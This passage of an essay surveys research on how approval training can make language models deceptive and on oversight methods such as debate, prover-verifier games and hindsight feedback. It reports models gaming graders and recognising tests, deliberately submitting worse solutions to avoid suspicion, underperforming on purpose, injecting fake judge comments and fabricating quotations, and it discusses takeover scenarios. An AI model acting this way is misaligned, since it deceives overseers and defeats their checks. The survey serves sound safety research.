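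Taken at face value, some of these traces describe strategic deception, since a model that decides to deceive someone for their own good still intends them to believe something false. But Williams and colleagues caution that a trace may not reflect the process that produced the answer, so they draw no firm conclusion about intent. Another reason for caution is that they had trained the model without a scratchpad, so it learned to encourage harmful urges before it had written any of these justifications.

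They called the pattern "motivated reasoning", the psychological term for arguing towards a conclusion one already favours. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, followed it through training in a model that did write out its reasoning from the start. They rewarded the model for one kind of choice, then instructed it to make the opposite one. As training went on, the model disobeyed more often and, in its reasoning, increasingly twisted the instructions to fit what it had learned. This also happened on harmless subjects, such as choosing between a smaller payment now and a larger one later.

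Howe and Carroll point out that motivated reasoning and unfaithful reasoning are different problems. A reasoning trace can accurately record the model's reasoning and still mislead its reader if that reasoning was slanted from the start.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that models produce more justifications when they have rules to get around. They taught a small open model from OpenAI to follow a written set of rules, including one against causing harm, and then rewarded it for answering certain harmful requests. Before 92% of its harmful answers, the model reasoned that the rules didn't apply to the request. A version without the training in rules did this before 34% of its harmful answers, and often gave no excuse in its reasoning. After training, both versions gave harmful answers at about the same rate.

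Motivated reasoning doesn't fit neatly into any of the three states. It resembles a financial adviser sincerely recommending whatever pays the highest commission. The commission biases his judgment, so more information about the products wouldn't correct his errors, but he isn't trying to make clients believe anything he considers false. If the traces are accurate, approval training can bias a model's judgment in the same way, and asking the model whether it meant to mislead would get an honest "no".

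### Models that reason about their graders

A model that reasons about how someone will score its answer is closer to the strategic state. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI reports that such reasoning became more common as it trained o3 to be more capable, before any safety training. OpenAI uses "metagaming" for any reasoning about scoring or supervision that isn't part of the situation the model has been given. In tests of whether the model behaves well, the share of reasoning traces in which it recognised that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training had included no such tests. Metagaming also increased in tests of ordinary engineering ability, and longer reasoning didn't account for the increase.

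The traces rarely showed what the model was trying to achieve. In one test the model considered more and more possibilities for what might earn reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. OpenAI says it couldn't read the reason for a misaligned action directly from the trace. In another test, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% after safety training, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing the reasoning down.

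Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, therefore looked for a test that doesn't rely on traces. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and lets its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour. A model that has merely received reward for a habit doesn't qualify. The test changes what the model believes about the grader:

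1. The researchers generate thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which OpenAI's automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty.
2. They generate a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set, so that the invented preferences become part of its general knowledge.
4. They give both copies the same assignment, which the model can complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor.

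The documents always put the grader in conflict with another authority. Without that conflict, a well-meaning model that learned what the grader rewards might conclude that people want the same thing, and change its behaviour for their sake.

| Stage of o3's training | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards finishing the task | Promise broken when the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
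|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model's honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. The researchers had also tried the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and in short programming tasks the method identified the right target each time.

These results are the best evidence so far that training can produce a model that acts on beliefs about its evaluator, but they concern versions of o3 without safety training, and the evaluator was a program. They also show an intention to win reward, which isn't the same as an intention to deceive, because the supervisor's false belief might only be a side effect.

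Models can also represent their graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which a detector found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the instructions nor the model's reasoning referred to one. When researchers pushed a later Anthropic model's internal activity away from the pattern that represented graders, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is stronger evidence than a detector alone provides, because it shows that the model used the information and that this helped it score well.

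In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers how its present actions might change it through later training. For example, it reasons that a bad action could be reinforced and become more likely in future. It did this unprompted, in tests that didn't mention training. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them by behaving well until training was over. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about graders during reinforcement learning.

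### Can training begin without intent and end with it?

A trained model can acquire intentions even if nothing in the training process intends a result. A model that can tell evaluators apart, as in the experiments with swayable users, gets more approval than one with a fixed habit, which pleases only the evaluators it suits. Training on approval therefore favours a model that represents the person it is talking to.

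A model with only two kinds of user could manage with two habits. As evaluators and tasks become more varied, a general ability to predict approval increasingly outperforms a long list of separate habits. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to increase reward-seeking. A model that chooses its replies by predicting which will win approval intends to win approval under the formal definitions, because it would have no reason to choose those replies if approval were certain whatever it said.

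A model that intends to win approval intends to deceive only if it also recognises that creating a false belief is the easiest way to win it. An honest answer may win just as much approval, in which case the model is honest, so its honesty depends on the evaluator's ability to check its answers.

The evidence that training can make models seek reward comes mostly from programming tasks, where the same kind of automated check recurs thousands of times. Højmark and colleagues think a model might reason explicitly about graders in such tasks but rely on rough rules about what pleases people in ordinary conversation. In that case, a model trained on users' ratings might remain indifferent to the grader much longer than one trained on automated tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted one open model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and by 86 after it was trained to cheat on programming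 tests. This is evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to reward-seeking, but researchers haven't shown that rewarding flattery does the same.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes today's systems as being at an intermediate stage. They routinely do unintended things to score well, such as playing down problems in their own work. Their motives are still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resemble a general aim of performing well in training and tests. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a given trait more common. This method could test such explanations directly.

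### What intent adds to the danger

A strategic model can change its tactics as soon as people stop falling for them, but a habit persists until further training weakens it. A strategic model could also behave well only where it expects someone to check. OpenAI gives the example of a model working where records are sensitive, which might conclude that nobody is likely to review its actions. Developers normally correct a bad habit by adding training examples in which the habit produces a different response from the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may fail with a reward-seeking model, because one that correctly predicts what the grader wants will pass every new example without changing its aim.

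A strategic model can also hide its actions. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would look suspicious. In *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, Apollo Research reported that GPT-5 deceived people less often than o3. But GPT-5 sometimes did badly in a test on purpose to keep abilities it needed for a longer-term goal. The goals in its instructions strongly influenced how often it deceived, so the behaviour didn't come from training alone.

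Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes one disaster that needs no such planning and another that does. The first arises because trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether he ought to vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning widens the gap between these two kinds of goal. In this scenario, companies, police forces and governments use it to pursue profit, low complaint figures or the appearance of solving problems. Manipulation steadily improves because it raises the measured results, and people slowly lose their influence over the future, with no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

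In the other scenario, training tries out many ways of behaving and may come across a system that wants influence for itself. Such a system would do well in training, because performing well is a good way to gain influence. If developers give more responsibility to systems that seem well-behaved, its best strategy is to seem well-behaved even though it isn't. The danger then comes suddenly, when many of these systems stop cooperating during a crisis. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce them. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, which makes such systems more likely. But training improves systems gradually, so a system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is clever enough to gain anything by pretending.

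Readers disputed where manipulation without intent belongs in this picture. One commenter suggested that AI-driven propaganda might leave everyone effectively insane, and saw this as an extreme case of optimizing what can be measured. Christiano treated it as a separate problem. Others doubt that the gradual scenario could be permanent without systems that seek power, because people who noticed that a measure was rewarding manipulation could change it unless something prevented them. On this view, intent mostly determines whether people can recover from the damage.

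I think that view is too reassuring when models are optimized for approval. People have to notice a problem before they can correct it, and outputs selected for approval include some that keep people satisfied when they shouldn't be.

### Concealment without a plan

Training can favour outputs that are hard to detect even if the model has no representation of anyone who might detect them. In an invented example, a model produces 100 open lies and 100 misleading hints, all of which users like, and a filter catches 95% of the lies but only 40% of the hints. Five lies and 60 hints remain, so hints make up more than nine in ten of the harmful examples that training reinforces. The model becomes subtler because the filter removed the obvious cases. Something similar happened when Williams and colleagues filtered their booking conversations, and the model learned to talk people out of their trips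 instead of lying about the tool.

The same process can produce a model that passes its tests and misbehaves elsewhere. Williams and colleagues compare their targeted models to ones with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model to be triggered by a certain cue. In their experiments, the cue was a sign that the user could be swayed, and no attacker was involved. The standard tests rarely contained that cue, so the models scored well without needing to recognise that they were being tested.

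Training can affect written reasoning in the same way. If developers penalise a model whenever its trace mentions deceiving someone, training favours traces that don't mention deception, whether or not the model still deceives. OpenAI warns that training directly against metagaming may only make it harder to detect. After such training, a trace that states no intent to deceive is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

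Selection can adapt a model only to the checks that affect its training, whereas a model that plans can prepare for checks it has never encountered. A new monitor that developers keep out of training should therefore catch many habits that earlier filters missed. This advantage is hard to preserve, because OpenAI notes that developers turn misbehaviour they catch after release into new tests and then improve the next model's results on them, which can favour behaviour that the monitor misses.

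## When training for approval favours the truth

Selecting for approval doesn't have to select for misleading answers. In the repaired reading experiment, a model trained on a learned score became more accurate once it had the full text of the story and the reward model could check its argument. Other researchers have tried to produce this result on purpose by giving the evaluator an opponent who looks for mistakes, training a checker alongside the system, or delaying the verdict until the evaluator has seen the consequences.

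### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't easily judge. Two systems argue against each other, and training rewards the one that a judge picks as the winner. The method assumes that lies are harder to defend than the truth against an equally capable opponent looking for flaws.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and the judge has time to check ten. Without help, the judge has a 1% chance of finding the mistake. If an opponent points to it, the judge has to check only that step. But some arguments are so long and complex that even a capable opponent who knows the conclusion is false can't find the mistake.

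In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on QuALITY, the reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read a story and argued for different answers over three rounds. The judge read the arguments but not the story. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser who had read the story argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions.

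| Help for the judge | Human judges correct | AI judges correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| Single adviser | 78% | 54% |
| Two debaters | 88% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the debaters were. They used four language models, some of which wrote several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model expected to persuade the judge best. This selection for approval never used the right answers. More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, because selection improved the arguments for right answers more than the arguments for wrong ones. More persuasive single advisers, with no opponent to answer them, made the judges less accurate.

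One explanation is that the models already argued well for right answers, so a lone adviser had more to gain from learning to defend wrong ones. The AI judge may also have been unusually easy to persuade. It sided with the single adviser about 90% of the time, according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a follow-up with a calibrated judge, meaning one whose confidence matches how often it is right. The debaters learned by arguing against copies of themselves. The judge again became more accurate as the debaters improved, while none of the single-adviser versions showed a significant gain.

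Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the program that verified quotations. Without it, a debater defending a wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not tell.

### Later tests of debate

Hiding the story from the judge favours debate, since quotations supply the missing text. A harder test is to show a weaker judge everything. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) did this with mathematics, programming and logic problems in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On these problems, debate had a smaller advantage over a single adviser and didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

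In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for the reason using 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles. One model proposed a solution, a critic was free to agree or disagree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. This meant that no model had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong.

Debate beat a single adviser in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, and rejected right ones about as often as before. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which often just summarized the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues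 treat these differences as a hypothesis about why debate helped, since they tested only five pairings. A single critique provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

Two studies tested human judges without hiding a text from them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views to assess claims about COVID-19. They judged more accurately with debate than with a single adviser, and fewer of them abandoned a correct belief. The benefit was largest for people with mainstream views.

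*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 507 people who judged statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of them started with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Among people who talked to a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The improvement after debate is real but modest, since guessing between two statements gives 50%. The two groups also began at different levels, which makes their final scores harder to compare.

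AI judges in the same study gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Using more AI judges didn't significantly help. This matters for training because AI judges, unlike people, can score millions of answers.

### Training against an opponent

Of these tests, only the 2024 follow-up trained the debaters to win. Training applies much more optimization pressure, so a judge that copes with ordinary debaters might still fail against trained ones.

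The 2026 mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues addressed this directly. The model that trained alone peaked at 72.6% accuracy before it learned to fool the judge. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. If r is the share of the judge's eight votes that accept the solution, the rewards were

solver's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r

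Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by training on the official answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, so a developer would not have to guess when to stop.

Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments in its solutions in which it pretended to be the judge or an opponent. After 30% of the training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's reasoning shrank from around 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, these tricks didn't appear, although the model still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

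In another version, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the model reached about the same peak accuracy as usual, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to convince the judge. This also happened without a critic, but in that case the model later fooled the judge again. So a reward for convincing a judge can favour honesty even in a model told to mislead, as long as the judge is hard enough to fool.

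The critic can also learn to fool the judge. When the researchers put no limit on its length, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. They fixed this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. Against a weaker judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and put its claims in bold and capital letters. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. They also mention a separate experiment in which critics learned to make spurious objections, although the solver's accuracy still rose.

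In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment separated the contributions of the two players by using best-of-n sampling instead of training. On programming tasks, choosing the solutions that a weak judge liked best raised approval and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed this, but optimizing the critic's arguments to win made no measurable difference. On visual puzzles, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic. The group used only 28 questions, so it could have missed small effects. Still, the results suggest that a competent critic may be enough without being trained to win, which would avoid the risk of training it to deceive.

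### Answers that people can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* that rewarding a model for correct answers instead of approval made its solutions harder for people to check. They trained the model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for a correct final answer. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate. Their accuracy fell most on the problems that the model often got wrong, where checking matters most.

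Kirchner and colleagues then added a checker, or verifier, which was a much smaller model. They told the main model, the prover, to play one of two roles. Training repeated two steps:

1. The verifier learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the official answers and solutions from earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned to convince the verifier. In its "helpful" role it earned reward for solutions that were right and convincing, and in its "sneaky" role for solutions that were wrong and convincing.

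In each round, the verifier therefore learned to recognize the tricks that had fooled its predecessor. The sneaky prover took longer and longer to find new ones, and its mistakes became subtler. The helpful prover became more accurate, while contractors could check its solutions about as well as they could before its training. The contractors had played no part in the training, so what made a solution easy for a small model to check also made it easy for people to check.

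The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only on correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this a "legibility tax" and suggest that developers might avoid it by having one model find the answer and another write a readable explanation. Training also became unstable when the verifier was extremely small, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

They also tried rewarding the prover for convincing the verifier whether or not its solution was correct, as ordinary approval training does. Each time the prover's accuracy collapsed, they retrained the verifier on correctly labelled examples of the prover's solutions. The collapse generally took longer to happen in later rounds, but contractors didn't become better at judging the solutions, although this part of the human study had flaws. The method also needs questions with known answers, which limits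 it to subjects where someone can already establish the truth.

### Feedback after the consequences

A person may be unable to judge advice when they receive it but able to judge it later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping assistant that learned to claim that products had features they lacked, and tried to correct this by delaying the feedback. After each conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, for example that the television doesn't have the 8K resolution the customer asked for, and the evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing the outcome.

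The two kinds of rating can be written as

immediate rating: value of the outcome the customer expects after the conversation

hindsight rating: value of the outcome that follows from the customer's decision

A false claim about resolution raises the immediate rating because it changes what the customer expects. It can't raise the hindsight rating this way, as long as the simulation of the outcome doesn't use the assistant's claims as input. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight generally reduces the mismatch between feedback and real benefit. The simulated outcome doesn't need to be perfectly accurate, because the assistant can't influence its errors.

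The study tested two versions of a small Llama model with 200 people. Each person had a requirement, asked the assistant about products, decided whether to buy, and gave a rating before and after learning whether the product met the requirement. The true benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any available suitable product divided by the price paid.

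| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Training on immediate ratings didn't produce honesty, even though people at first rated the honest assistant almost as highly as the other one. A developer who collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant.

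The benefit depends on what people learn later. In the shop, the requirement was fixed before the conversation and the outcome was a matter of fact. Delay lets people discover that a claim about the world was false, but it doesn't help if the system has changed the standard by which they judge the outcome. People must also see the consequences, and a traveller who was talked out of a trip may never see them.

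### Scores that don't depend on human approval

Since 2025, developers have relied more on rewards that a program can compute, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or software passes its tests. Elasky and colleagues note that models trained this way rival the best people on such tasks, but that progress is slower in areas like creative writing and designing scientific experiments. Training in those areas still depends heavily on ratings from experts or other models.

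How much this helps depends on what the program checks. A formal proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. It has no moods or beliefs to exploit. But a person still has to decide whether the formal statement means what they intended, and a system could exploit a mismatch.

Software tests cover only the inputs someone thought to include. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the score came from two easy tests and involved no human opinion, yet training on it led the model to write wrong programs that also fooled people. Answer keys check only the final answer, so a model can get it right through bad reasoning or reasoning nobody can follow.

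When the judge is another model, the problem mostly shifts to that model's weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues tried two simple fixes, asking the judge to choose between two solutions and making the solver write in numbered steps. With each fix, the solver fooled the judge more quickly or more severely than before.

Models trained against an AI judge earned nearly as much reward on new problems as on their training problems, while models trained on official answers showed a much larger gap. One explanation is that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skill is specific to the kind of problem. A trick learned on a few questions could therefore spread to all of them, so even a small share of badly graded questions could be dangerous.

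### When misleading answers stop paying

The methods that worked penalise a system more for its errors. An opponent exposes an error to the judge, a trained verifier detects it, or the customer discovers it after the purchase. The hypothetical example of made-up evidence shows how large the penalty has to be. Suppose a critic comments on every answer before the evaluator decides. The first row has the original acceptance rates.

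| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers with made-up evidence accepted | Plain wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Critic exposes half of the fabrications | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Critic talks the evaluator out of half of all answers | 40% | 35% | 20% |

If the critic exposes half of the fabrications, making up evidence earns less approval than admitting to having none. Any exposure rate above about 43% is enough, because 70% × (1 − 0.43) is roughly 40%. Learning the right answer also becomes more valuable, since it adds 40 percentage points of approval instead of 10.

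A critic who is merely persuasive doesn't help. In the last row, approval falls for every kind of answer, but fabrication still gets more approval than a plain wrong answer and almost as much as the truth. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that critics helped only when they could tell right from wrong better than the judge and the judge checked what they said.

Training for approval stops favouring the truth where nobody can check the answer. Khan and colleagues expect debate to work when it rests on evidence that the judge can verify, such as quotations or data. There is no such evidence for whether someone should leave their partner, and a proof checker or answer key can't settle the question either. Kenton and colleagues warn that when there is no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery.

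Flattery raises a further difficulty because the evaluator may not want to be corrected. A critic could tell a user that a chatbot's praise for their poem is undeserved, and the user might still give the praise a thumbs-up. Debate assumes a judge who is trying to find the truth. Paid evaluators have some reason to do so, especially when they earn more for correct judgments, but people rating conversations about their own lives have no duty to. A chatbot that learns from their ratings usually has no opponent in the conversation, and its developer has a commercial reason not to add one, since it would make the product slower and less pleasant to use.
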